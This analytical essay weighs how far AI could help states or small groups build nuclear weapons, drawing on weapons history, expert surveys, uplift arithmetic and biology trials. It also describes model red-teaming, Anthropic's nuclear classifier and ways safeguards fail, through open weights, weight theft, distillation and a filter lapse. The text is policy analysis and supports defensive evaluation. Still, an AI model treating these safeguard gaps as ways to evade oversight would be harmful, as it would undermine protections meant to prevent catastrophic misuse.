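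Livermore gave the job to two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. They began in the spring of 1964. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They had to produce a credible design for a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield, which a small nation could build in small numbers to gain influence in foreign affairs. They could use only published literature and unclassified technical help, including computing. The physicists and the committee of laboratory staff supervising them could communicate only in writing, because an expert's facial expression might have revealed that the physicists were on the right track.

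The work took three years, with the physicists working part-time, rather than the one year Livermore had expected. The experiment ended in April 1967 with a "hypothetical test" on paper, and nobody built anything. Two Livermore scientists then wrote a critique of the design.

A State Department notice from the time called the design workable. James Frank, the experienced weapons designer who edited the final report, told official audiences that the experiment had succeeded. Dobson recalled decades later that Frank had privately compared the likely explosion to Hiroshima.

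Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, is much less sure that the design would have worked. In the few uncensored lines of the critique, the reviewers wrote that the laboratory's calculations disagreed with the physicists' figures and that confidence in the predicted yield seemed unwarranted. Wellerstein concludes that there is no evidence that the design would have worked or that it would have failed. Frank's statement to officials, which the National Security Archive has since published, supports the view that it would have worked, but censors removed his reasons, so outsiders still can't check his judgement.

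Even if the experiment had completely succeeded, the physicists and their circumstances would still have been unusual. Frank doubted that any three physicists could have done it, and ranked these three in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. They had the library and computers of a weapons laboratory. Unlike the scientists at Los Alamos, they also knew from the start that a bomb was possible.

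The experiment suggests that design was already a modest obstacle for a state by 1967. Most governments that could afford a nuclear industry could also hire three good physicists, yet only a handful of countries have built weapons since. An AI model that did the same work in a week would save such a government some time on a task it could already manage. A small group might not have physicists that good, so it would gain more. But it would still have only a design on paper, which Wellerstein points out is little compared with producing the material and making and assembling the parts without getting killed. Selden thought a terrorist group could build a weapon, but only with great technical skill and a lot of resources.

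### Could the knowledge be lost?

MacKenzie and Spinardi gave skill far more weight than the Nth Country Experiment would suggest. They argued from the history of weapons programmes and interviews with designers that much of the necessary knowledge exists only in people. If the designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would become "uninvented" in a qualified sense, and anyone who wanted them again would have to repeat much of the original work.

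They set out the evidence for general readers in a newspaper article of the same year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* Some leading physicists in the Manhattan Project thought that design would be easy once they had the fissile material, but Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American bomb in June 1945. With Stalin's full support, Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

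It's unclear how much of these delays came from missing skill, because both countries also had to build an industry to make their material, and the Soviet Union had to do so in the ruins of a war. Livermore is better evidence about skill, because the United States already had that industry. Dennis recounts that the laboratory, founded in 1952, had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, and its first two test devices still failed. One explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. But Livermore's designers had chosen to try something new, and they might still have been able to copy a proven weapon.

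Designing nuclear weapons also takes long experience. According to Dennis, the American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and even at the height of the Cold War the country had only about 50 people at that level. The laboratories' computer programs didn't replace this experience, and between 10 and 30% of American nuclear tests checked whether the programs predicted explosions correctly. A newcomer with excellent AI would still lack the secret results of those tests and couldn't get them by reasoning alone.

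The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different standards. Livermore asked three people for one credible design. MacKenzie and Spinardi mostly described what it takes to produce weapons that a government will rely on, and they said nothing in their research ruled out a crude device made fairly quickly by people willing to take short cuts. The need for tacit knowledge is therefore a stronger barrier to building a dependable arsenal than to building a single weapon that might not work. A state that wants to deter its enemies needs some confidence in its weapons, whereas a terrorist group might accept a high chance of failure and, Wellerstein adds, a far smaller explosion than a state would want.

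Dennis thinks that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a state's nuclear programme but doesn't stop it. The programme fails more often at the beginning, costs more and takes longer. The delay gives other governments time to notice and respond, so if AI shortened it, proliferation could become more likely even if AI never helped anyone do something that was previously impossible.

### AI in place of scarce experts

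Allison and Herzog make the strongest case that AI will lower this barrier. They note that language models in 2023 matched undergraduates on some standardised tests, and that by 2025 models were competent at some scientific and engineering tasks that had seemed to require human experts. In their worst case, leading models could rival an entire weapons design team within a few years. A model trained on scientific papers, technical manuals and simulation data might also guide less experienced staff through work they could not have done from the documents alone.

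Unlike a stolen blueprint, an AI model can answer questions. Staff who follow written instructions get stuck when something goes wrong that the writer didn't foresee. They can describe the problem to a model and get an answer that fits their case, much as an apprentice would from an experienced colleague. If much of tacit knowledge is knowing which faults matter and what to try next, staff can learn a good deal of it through conversation.

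But a model can only pass on what it has learned or can work out. The basic science of nuclear weapons is public, while the detailed experience of the weapons laboratories is secret and mostly absent from training data. Sceptics infer that AI can't go beyond published science. Allison and Herzog reply that models have begun to produce original proofs and scientific results, so their training data may not limit them for long. They have been right about the direction of progress, but their argument is strongest for problems that can be solved by calculation. Finding out how a particular material behaves in a particular workshop requires experiments.

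### Programmes that had help and still struggled

Outsiders have offered weapons programmes expert help before, often with poor results. Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (2025) examines why new technology has had so little effect on the number of nuclear states. It counts at least fourteen transfers of sensitive nuclear technology between 1958 and 2002 and finds that their success was limited.

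He explains this by dividing the spread of a technology into four stages. In diffusion, new users get access to it. In adoption, they put it to work, but may fail because they lack tacit knowledge, trained staff or supporting industries. In integration, they reorganise their existing programme around it, but may fail because the programme is badly run or its leaders don't care enough. In stabilisation, other countries respond with measures such as arms control. Most alarm about new technology is about diffusion, but much of the difficulty comes in the later stages.

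Montgomery tests this on the network run by A.Q. Khan, because it looks like the case where diffusion should have worked best. Khan stole plans for uranium enrichment equipment from Urenco, a European company, for Pakistan's weapons programme. His network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and did not explain the designers' choices. Pakistan needed about six years to get a working version, compared with an average of two for countries that developed their own equipment. Iran and Libya had the same problems and less industry to solve them. Khan said they lacked the infrastructure, the trained people and the know-how.

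The network also made its customers easier to detect, because they were all buying the same parts and intelligence services knew what to look for. In 2003 the United States and Britain intercepted a shipment for Libya that they had tracked from the factory. North Korea had more success with the network's technology. Montgomery accepts that it has helped the country build a larger arsenal, although North Korea's first test in 2006 didn't depend on it.

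He concludes that the net effect of new technologies, AI included, "is likely to be small". Allison and Herzog object that earlier technologies were mainly hardware, which each programme had to learn from scratch. They argue that AI is a general commercial product, so most states will already have people who are good at using it. They compare this with Ukraine, where people who raced drones as a hobby became the core of the army's drone operations.

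The objection is convincing for some of Khan's failures. A capable AI model could suggest why a designer had chosen one material over another, or help an engineer find the fault in a machine. The objection is much less convincing for the rest. Skilled use of AI doesn't give a country factories, stop rival teams from fighting over money, as they did in Pakistan, or make a ruler want a bomb when he mainly wants something to bargain with, as may have been true of Libya. Montgomery cites research finding that most kinds of personal dictatorship seek nuclear weapons more often than other governments and succeed less often, because they run their programmes badly.

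His forecast also assumes that AI will behave like earlier technologies, none of which could take over part of the engineers' own work. If AI can do so, a programme might need fewer experts, and a badly run government might find a smaller team easier to manage.

### Who gains most

*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) is a year-long study of specialists' views, based on interviews, a workshop and a survey of about 150 questions. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency paid for it, and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation published it in January 2026. Between 20 and 42 people answered each of the main nuclear questions. The specialists broadly agreed that over the next five to ten years AI would be "an accelerator, not an equaliser", meaning that it would help programmes that already had skills and resources more than it would help beginners.

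States with strong technical staff stand to gain most from AI, because they can train specialised models on their own secret data and use the results in real plants. But established nuclear powers perfected their designs long ago and have less left to improve. Bajema and Zarka expect AI to have a larger effect on nuclear programmes in countries that are new to weapons work. Together, this suggests that AI would most help states that have good engineers and some nuclear industry but no experience of weapons. The decision not to build a bomb also matters most for these states.

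For small groups and weaker states, AI mainly makes public information easier to find and understand. The experts doubted that this would help such groups much. Many said that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't act on the answers. They also worried that AI would make mistakes a beginner couldn't spot. That concern has weakened as models have improved, but the first objection doesn't depend on how good the answers are.

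Bajema and Zarka also question whether would-be builders would use AI much. Other countries solved the main technical problems decades ago without it, and past programmes mostly preferred proven methods. An AI project also adds its own demands, including specialists who rarely work in the same institution as nuclear engineers. This argument applies best to states that would have to build specialised AI systems. It is weaker for general-purpose models, which cost so little to use that anyone could try one without a strong reason.

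The survey records the informed opinions of a few dozen people, most of them from the United States and its allies, rather than measurements. It also deliberately excludes more speculative possibilities, so its conclusion provides little evidence about superintelligence. Other specialists sound more worried. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 32 experts, lists a higher risk of proliferation and nuclear terrorism among its findings, but doesn't address how much AI would help groups with little skill of their own.

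### Material as the main bottleneck

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop the most advanced AI, spent 2025 discussing these risks with nuclear security specialists. Its *Research Update* (30 January 2026) reports that the main bottleneck for someone with malicious aims is "access to high-quality nuclear material rather than hazardous nuclear knowledge". It therefore suggests that testing and strengthening security at nuclear sites may do more good than concentrating on what AI models can do.

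The specialists named theft of weapons-usable material and sabotage that releases radiation from a nuclear facility as the most severe outcomes. They thought AI was more likely to accelerate these existing threats, by making it easier to gather information, plan and deceive people, than to create new ones. Nuclear sites have several independent layers of physical and digital security, with the heaviest protection around the most dangerous material. They also keep details of their security secret, and AI could most plausibly weaken this part of their protection.

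The Forum calls its findings preliminary. It limited the discussions to civilian sites and materials, and left out weapons design because much of the subject is secret. So the statement about the bottleneck is what specialists believe, and the project did not compare the two barriers. That view isn't fully independent of Bajema and Zarka's study, since the same Vienna centre helped to run the workshops. It also suits AI companies to conclude that the most useful work lies with the operators of nuclear sites. But history supports their conclusion here. Iraq, for example, had money, bought much of the equipment it wanted and pursued a bomb for years. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that by its defeat in 1991 it still had not worked out how to produce the material, although it had not finished a design either.

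A small group would have to obtain material that someone else has made, so the barrier it faces is the security around that material. An AI model that improved how an enrichment plant runs would be useful to a state but not to the group. A model that helped people get past security would matter more to the group than to a state, because a state that wants an arsenal needs a continuing supply of material.

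### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose that intellectual work makes up 20% of the effort of building a weapon, and that AI does all of it. The effort once needed for four weapons would then produce five, a productivity gain of a quarter. But each weapon would still take 80% of the original effort, so the programme would still be large.

More generally, if intellectual work is a share *s* of the total effort and AI makes it *k* times more efficient, the fraction of effort remaining is (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*. With *s* at 20%, AI that makes the work ten times more efficient leaves 82% of the effort, and even unlimited further improvement at that work would only lower this to 80%.

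Nobody knows what share of the work is intellectual. Los Alamos took 4% of the Manhattan Project's money, but the plants that made the fissile material also took a lot of intellectual work, so the total share was larger. The table shows how the result depends on this share and on whether AI also reduces the physical work.

| Share of the effort that is intellectual | Effort left if AI makes that share free | Effort left if AI also halves the physical work | Effort left if AI also cuts the physical work by 90% |
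|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 96% | 48% | 9.6% |
| 20% | 80% | 40% | 8% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 5% |

For a state, this arithmetic may overstate the time saved. If designers finish while others are still building the plants, eliminating the design work wouldn't bring the first weapon any closer. The arithmetic can also understate AI's effect, because it assumes that the programme would have succeeded anyway. A country with money and factories may never finish if nobody there can solve one crucial problem. Solving that problem might take only 1% of the total effort but determine whether the country gets a bomb.

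For a small group, the chance of success is a better measure than effort. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of obtaining material and, if it does, a 1 in 10 chance of turning it into a working weapon. Its overall chance is 1 in 10,000. If AI made the second step certain, the overall chance would rise tenfold, to 1 in 1,000. Material would still be the bottleneck, because more knowledge could not raise the chance any further. The Forum's finding therefore limits how much danger AI can add through knowledge alone, but it doesn't show that the added danger would be small compared with today's risk.

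### What it would take to cut the physical share

One objection to the bottleneck argument is that AI won't be limited to intellectual work. Bajema and Zarka accept this, writing that AI combined with robotics could take over hands-on tasks, and that AI able to advance science by itself could quickly reduce the tacit knowledge a programme needs. In the table, halving the physical work reduces the total more than eliminating all the intellectual work does, unless intellectual work is more than a third of the total.

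For that to happen, robots would have to do skilled work in places where mistakes are dangerous, without an expert present. The specialists in Bajema and Zarka's survey expected robotics and 3D printing to bring modest gains for ordinary components over the next decade and were sceptical about the most specialised parts. The history of the polymerase chain reaction suggests that such forecasts can underestimate progress once someone has a commercial reason to automate a skill, as biology laboratories did. Few businesses have such a reason to automate the skills peculiar to nuclear weapons, so the gains would have to come from robots versatile enough to learn those skills without commercial demand for them.

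The work itself would also have to be possible to speed up. Robots can replace workers and build a plant faster, but the plant can still process only so much material in a day. Allison and Herzog, who are otherwise impressed by what AI might do, write that limits on material and throughput would hold "even with superintelligent design aids", so they build a ceiling into their model. More plants would raise the limit, but they would require more equipment and raw material and give other countries more to notice. A much easier way of producing fissile material, if one exists, would remove the limit.

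A state could benefit from partial success. If robots and better planning halved the cost of a programme and shortened it by several years, some governments that now think a bomb is too expensive or would take too long to build might reconsider. They would still need to buy or build the robots and keep other countries from stopping the work.

A small group would need a far greater change. Even if AI cut the physical cost of a project like the Manhattan Project by 99%, from about $20 billion to $200 million in 1996 dollars, the group would still need that money and somewhere to put the plant. Until AI cuts the cost by much more than that, a small group's chances depend on whether it can get material that a state has already made.

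## What tests of AI models show and what model safeguards can do

The example above, in which a small group became ten times as likely to build a weapon, used invented figures. Real figures would have to come from tests that compare people who have an AI model with people who don't. Researchers have run such tests in biology. No company or government appears to have published one for nuclear weapons, and secrecy makes it hard for anyone outside a government to run one.

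### What uplift means

Uplift is how much an AI system raises someone's chance of success compared with using other tools alone. If the chance is *p*₀ with other tools alone and *p*₁ with the AI system as well, uplift can be measured as the ratio *p*₁/*p*₀ or the difference *p*₁ − *p*₀. The small group's chance rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, a ratio of 10 but a difference of only 0.09 percentage points. The difference is more useful for estimating harm, because multiplying it by the number of groups that try gives the expected number of extra weapons. That number is about 0.009 for ten such groups and about 0.9 for a thousand.

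The phrase "other tools" also needs a precise definition. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the 2024 revision, quotes a threshold that compared full access to a model with "2023-level online resources". The comparison was for people with funding and up to a year to spend, but no specialist training. A fixed baseline like this captures everything AI has added since 2023. If testers compared each new model only with the previous one, they could miss a large total increase built up in small steps.

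A good test needs to compare two groups that differ only in whether they have the model, which researchers usually achieve by assigning people at random. The task has to resemble the real one, including the manual parts, because a model that does well on exam questions may be little help with hands-on work. The test also has to measure whether the work succeeded. Asking participants or experts how helpful the model seemed is easier but much less reliable.

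### Why outsiders can't grade a nuclear test

Nuclear weapons make the last two requirements very hard to meet. Testers can't let volunteers produce fissile material, and it has no safe substitute, whereas a biology student can practise on a harmless virus. Testers could set a written exercise instead, but the knowledge needed to grade the answers is classified. Even telling a company which of its model's answers were right would reveal sensitive information, because a confirmed answer is more useful than a list of guesses. The Nth Country Experiment had the same problem, as the reasons for judging it a success are still secret.

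The Frontier Model Forum says that companies without detailed threat information struggle to decide how capable a model must be to count as dangerous. The Forum wants to design shared tests that need no classified information, but in January 2026 it still listed this as possible future work.

Governments can do the testing themselves. In April 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began "red-teaming" Anthropic's models, with its experts trying to get dangerous help out of them. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that they worked in a top-secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading AI model. They tested Claude 3 Sonnet and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Officials thought the risk worth at least a year of testing, but the public doesn't know what they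 found. Anthropic later described a safeguard that grew out of this work, but its account gives no results for the models themselves.

### What companies have published

Companies report most of their tests in system cards, documents that they publish alongside a new model. Anthropic's card of 1 September 2026 covers Claude Fable 5.1, which is open to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer restrictions for vetted users. The card applies two thresholds for weapons:

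- CB-1: the model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
- CB-2: the model can stand in for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind.

The card's summary of findings covers these thresholds and two risks from AI that acts on its own. The summary contains no finding on nuclear or radiological weapons. It covers them only indirectly, because one of the two risks is AI that could automate or greatly accelerate the work of top research teams in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not at that level, but based this on the pace of its own AI research and didn't discuss weapons research.

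Anthropic used to set one threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added protections against help with all four. It said it concentrated first on biological weapons because of their possible consequences. It has since revised its policy several times, and Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.3, in force from 26 May 2026, as the latest. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's announcement of 9 November, highlights safeguards for cybersecurity and biology.

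Anthropic still has a nuclear policy, but it is in a different document, the framework Anthropic wrote to comply with a California law. The law, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. Anthropic says the framework covers radiological and nuclear threats and sorts models into tiers for each risk.

Other companies have also differed on whether to set a nuclear threshold. In 2025 OpenAI had no threshold for nuclear and radiological risk, which it treated as a subject for further research, while Google DeepMind's threshold covered all four kinds of weapon. A template from METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, follows the European Union's code of practice. It lists the four kinds of weapon together as one of its main risk categories, alongside cyber attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

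A threshold that covers both biological and nuclear weapons can leave the nuclear risk unmeasured. If a company decides that its model may have reached the threshold because of its abilities in biology, the company adds the protections and does not need to find out how much the model would help with nuclear weapons.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 is a review of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It found that several leading companies had added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models might help novices develop chemical or biological weapons, according to *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026). This finding reflects the companies' uncertainty and doesn't cover nuclear weapons. Herzog and colleagues want a standing forum where developers and outside security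 experts jointly decide which new capabilities need limits. More than 100 specialists met in California in April 2026 to start work on safeguards for nuclear and biological risks. Governments have moved more slowly. At the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference that spring, specific language on AI-related nuclear risks was dropped from the final draft.

Companies have a reasonable case for putting biology first. If fissile material is the main barrier, better technical advice adds less danger in the nuclear field than in biology, where materials are easier to get. But without published tests of models' nuclear risk, outsiders can't tell whether each new model is more useful to a nuclear weapons programme than the last.

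### The nuclear classifier

The best-documented nuclear safeguard is a classifier that Anthropic built with the NNSA and the US Energy Department's laboratories and announced in August 2025. A classifier is an AI system that sorts content into categories, as a spam filter does with email. This one labels conversations about nuclear subjects as concerning or benign, so Claude can keep helping students, doctors and reactor engineers while the company looks for people who want a weapon.

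Anthropic explains how it and the NNSA worked together even though the NNSA couldn't share its secrets and Anthropic couldn't share its users' conversations. After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA wrote a list of signs that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones, at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, then used examples from the NNSA to generate artificial test prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels for these prompts, Anthropic improved the classifier, and they repeated the process.

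The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms on the benign ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. About 73% of the prompts must have been concerning, because the 5.2% of them that it missed made up the 3.8% of all labels that were wrong. If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were benign. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless conversations would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of labeling all 80 correctly. So the test suggests that false alarms are uncommon, but it was too small to show that they are rare enough for a service with millions of users.

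Anthropic then ran the classifier on a share of real conversations, where it raised some false alarms. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged some people who were only discussing the news. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classed these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic gave no detection rate for real conversations, which would be hard to calculate because nobody knows how many dangerous conversations the classifier missed.

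Anthropic said it would share the method with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's January 2026 update mentions classifiers as one option, but finds substantial uncertainty about which further measures are needed and which industry should take them. Anthropic (2026) lists seven areas of misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse and conventional weapons, but not nuclear weapons. Perhaps few people tried to misuse its models for nuclear weapons, but the company may also have missed some attempts or kept them confidential.

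### When dangerous requests are rare

When almost every conversation is harmless, even a very low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose people have 10 million conversations about nuclear subjects, and 1 in 100,000, or 100 in total, are dangerous. A classifier that detects 94.8% of dangerous conversations would flag about 95 of them and miss about 5. The table shows how many harmless conversations it would also flag.

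| False-alarm rate | Dangerous conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | about 100,000 | about 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 106 |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 1,000 | about 1 in 12 |

If a fraction *b* of conversations is dangerous, and the classifier detects a fraction *d* of those and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the rest, the share of flags that are dangerous is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*). When *b* is tiny, that share depends far more on *f* than on *d*. In the middle row, raising detection to 100% would add only 5 true alarms, and the 10,000 false ones would remain.

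If a second check dismissed 99% of the false alarms in the middle row and kept all the true ones, reviewers would have about 195 conversations to read, and nearly half of them would be dangerous. The effect of false alarms also depends on what the company does with flagged conversations. Reviewing 10,000 harmless conversations takes staff time, whereas blocking them stops 10,000 people from getting legitimate help.

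In August 2026, Anthropic loosened Claude Fable 5's safeguards to reduce false alarms, so that the model blocked about 85% fewer biology requests (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It kept its restrictions on work such as virology and toxicology, which can serve both medicine and weapons.

### A trial in a working laboratory

The closest thing to a proper measurement of how much AI helps people make weapons comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each person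 had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to work on five tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI.

The main outcome was whether a person completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

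AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a gap that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more people in the AI group. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore doesn't rule out that AI made no difference, or that it doubled people's chances.

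The range is wide because few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the core tasks.

Records of what people did suggest why the models disappointed them. The models gave clear instructions for growing cells, but they often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices couldn't easily spot these errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because some manual skills are easier to learn from video than from text. People who used AI more didn't do better, at least at growing cells.

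### From biology to nuclear weapons

The trial is a poor guide to nuclear weapons, mainly because it did not test whether people could acquire materials, the hardest step in building a nuclear weapon. Hong and colleagues gave everyone a stocked laboratory, so the trial also did not test whether people could set up a workplace. A nuclear trial designed the same way would give participants their fissile material, so even a large effect would be weak evidence about whether a real group could succeed.

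The participants were also novices, while the main nuclear worry is about states with skilled engineers, who can ask better questions and spot bad answers. Hong and colleagues suggest that these abilities may be why AI has helped trained researchers more than it helped their novices. But a model can pass on less about nuclear weapons than about biology, because weapons laboratories don't publish their methods in detail as biologists do. Because these differences have opposite effects, nobody can use the trial's figure of 1.4 as an estimate for nuclear weapons.

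Another problem is that the models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case. Later models are much better at the kind of research where the novices' models failed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's November 2026 tests, in which teams of experts had 16 hours to produce a research plan. Graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Claude Opus 5.5 two months earlier. But these are estimates, not results from a comparison group, and no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model remains below the CB-2 threshold, but doubts that these tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

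### Acting before the evidence is in

In September 2026, Anthropic decided to treat Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, its lower threshold. Anthropic (2026) found the model about as capable as earlier models that it had "conservatively treated" as able to help, so it gave Opus 5.5 similar protections, including real-time filters. It didn't claim to have measured a large effect, so the decision doesn't contradict the trial, which found no significant benefit to novices. According to the Mythos 5.1 card, it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold.

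In their trial, Hong and colleagues looked for evidence that AI helps and didn't find enough. Anthropic instead acts as if AI gives serious help unless it can rule that out. A company that waited for a statistically significant result from a trial of this size could miss a doubling of the risk.

This caution matters because experts can disagree widely on the judgements behind such decisions. Two of the chemistry experts who tested Mythos 5.1 rated its help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert, while a third called it very weak and scored it zero. MCNAIR, which reviewed the published evidence from outside the company, points out that the decision on the higher threshold depends heavily on tests run by people.

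For nuclear weapons, there is too little public evidence to support either approach. No trial has tested for an effect, and outsiders can't check whether a company has good grounds for ruling one out.

### Where model safeguards stop working

Model safeguards work only on copies of a model that its developer controls, and only while the developer keeps them switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. A filter's test score does not account for such lapses.

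Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can then run such an "open-weight" model. The developer can't monitor those copies with its classifiers, ban users, or recall the model if it later proves dangerous. The remaining option is to remove documents containing dangerous knowledge from the training data, which the Frontier Model Forum calls promising but unproven. This is likely to work better for facts found in a few documents than for general physics and engineering, which a model needs for ordinary work and from which a capable model might deduce a good deal of dangerous knowledge. If open-weight models trail the leading ones by some months, safeguards on the leading models delay access to dangerous capabilities for about that long, which can give defenders a head start.

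A stolen model poses the same problem, except that the developer may not know a copy exists. Anthropic's protections for models at CB-1 include security against the theft of weights. Someone can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by training another model on its answers. Anthropic's report on misuse also covers this method, called distillation.

States that train their own models don't need to steal one. They decide what their models will refuse and can add their own secret data. A company's safeguards are therefore most effective against people who depend on its models, such as a small group without the money or staff to build its own, and least effective against the states that could gain most from AI.

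## Pure fusion, nuclear isomers, antimatter and quark fusion as weapons

Companies and governments test whether AI models can help people build weapons that already exist. A more capable AI might help someone build a weapon that nobody has built. Physicists have considered several that would need only known physics: bombs powered by fusion alone, by energy trapped in excited nuclei, by antimatter, or by the fusion of heavy quarks. To judge each idea, it helps to ask how much energy the weapon stores, what it takes to make or set off, whether it can be stored until needed, and whether greater intelligence could remove the main obstacle or the obstacle comes from the laws of physics.

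### Pure fusion

Today's hydrogen bombs use a fission explosion to ignite their fusion fuel, so they all contain fissile material. A pure-fusion weapon would ignite the fuel some other way. Fusion fuel holds about four times as much energy per kilogram as uranium-235. Storing it isn't the main problem. Deuterium is stable and occurs in ordinary water. Tritium is rare, and half of any stock decays in about 12 years, but nuclear states already manage this.

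The hard part is igniting fusion without a fission explosion, and the National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Livermore shows how much equipment that takes. It focuses 192 laser beams on a pellet of fuel a few millimetres across. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Building NIF* describes a building ten storeys tall and three football fields wide, made with more than 55,000 cubic metres of concrete. Construction took 12 years, and the price rose from $1.2 billion to $3.5 billion, according to Physics Today's *LLNL's laser fusion facility complete, but will it work?* (2009). In 2022 NIF became the first laboratory to get more energy out of fusion than its lasers delivered to the target. NNSA (2026) noted in April that no other facility had done so.

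Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports that in NIF's record shot, on 7 April 2025, 2.08 million joules of laser light produced 8.6 million joules of fusion energy. That is about as much energy as two kilograms of TNT release. The 2.08 million joules exclude the electricity that the lasers draw, which is far more than the light that reaches the target. The table compares the record with the yields that NIF's director expects from later machines (Brunton, 2026, *National Ignition Facility Update*).

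| Machine | Fusion energy per shot | TNT equivalent | Shots needed to equal one kiloton |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIF, record of April 2025 | 8.6 million joules | 2 kilograms | about 490,000 |
| NIF after an upgrade, from 2032 | over 30 million joules | over 7 kilograms | up to 140,000 |
| A successor in the 2040s | over 200 million joules | over 48 kilograms | up to 21,000 |

The yield can grow much faster than the laser energy because once fusion starts, it heats the surrounding fuel and causes more fusion. NNSA expects the planned upgrade to raise fusion output by about 300% with about 20% more laser energy. The yield therefore isn't the best measure of how far away a weapon is. The larger problem is that a weapon would have to replace a ten-storey building with something an aircraft or missile could carry.

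Better design and workmanship can also raise the yield without a larger laser. An improved target produced 5 million joules in early 2025, and a repeat with nearly the same laser energy produced the record of 8.6 million. The laboratory credits the increase to a higher-quality target and better delivery of the laser light. It now uses AI for some of the design work. In one demonstration, AI agents took a hand-drawn sketch and a plain-language request, set up and ran thousands of physics simulations, and produced a new target design.

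Allison and Herzog mention in passing, without arguing for it, that AI might make pure-fusion warheads possible for states that already have nuclear weapons. They are probably right about who would benefit, because these states have the large machines, the secret test data and the experienced designers. Even so, the US Energy Department has disclosed that it once invested substantially in a pure-fusion weapon and got no credible design from it.

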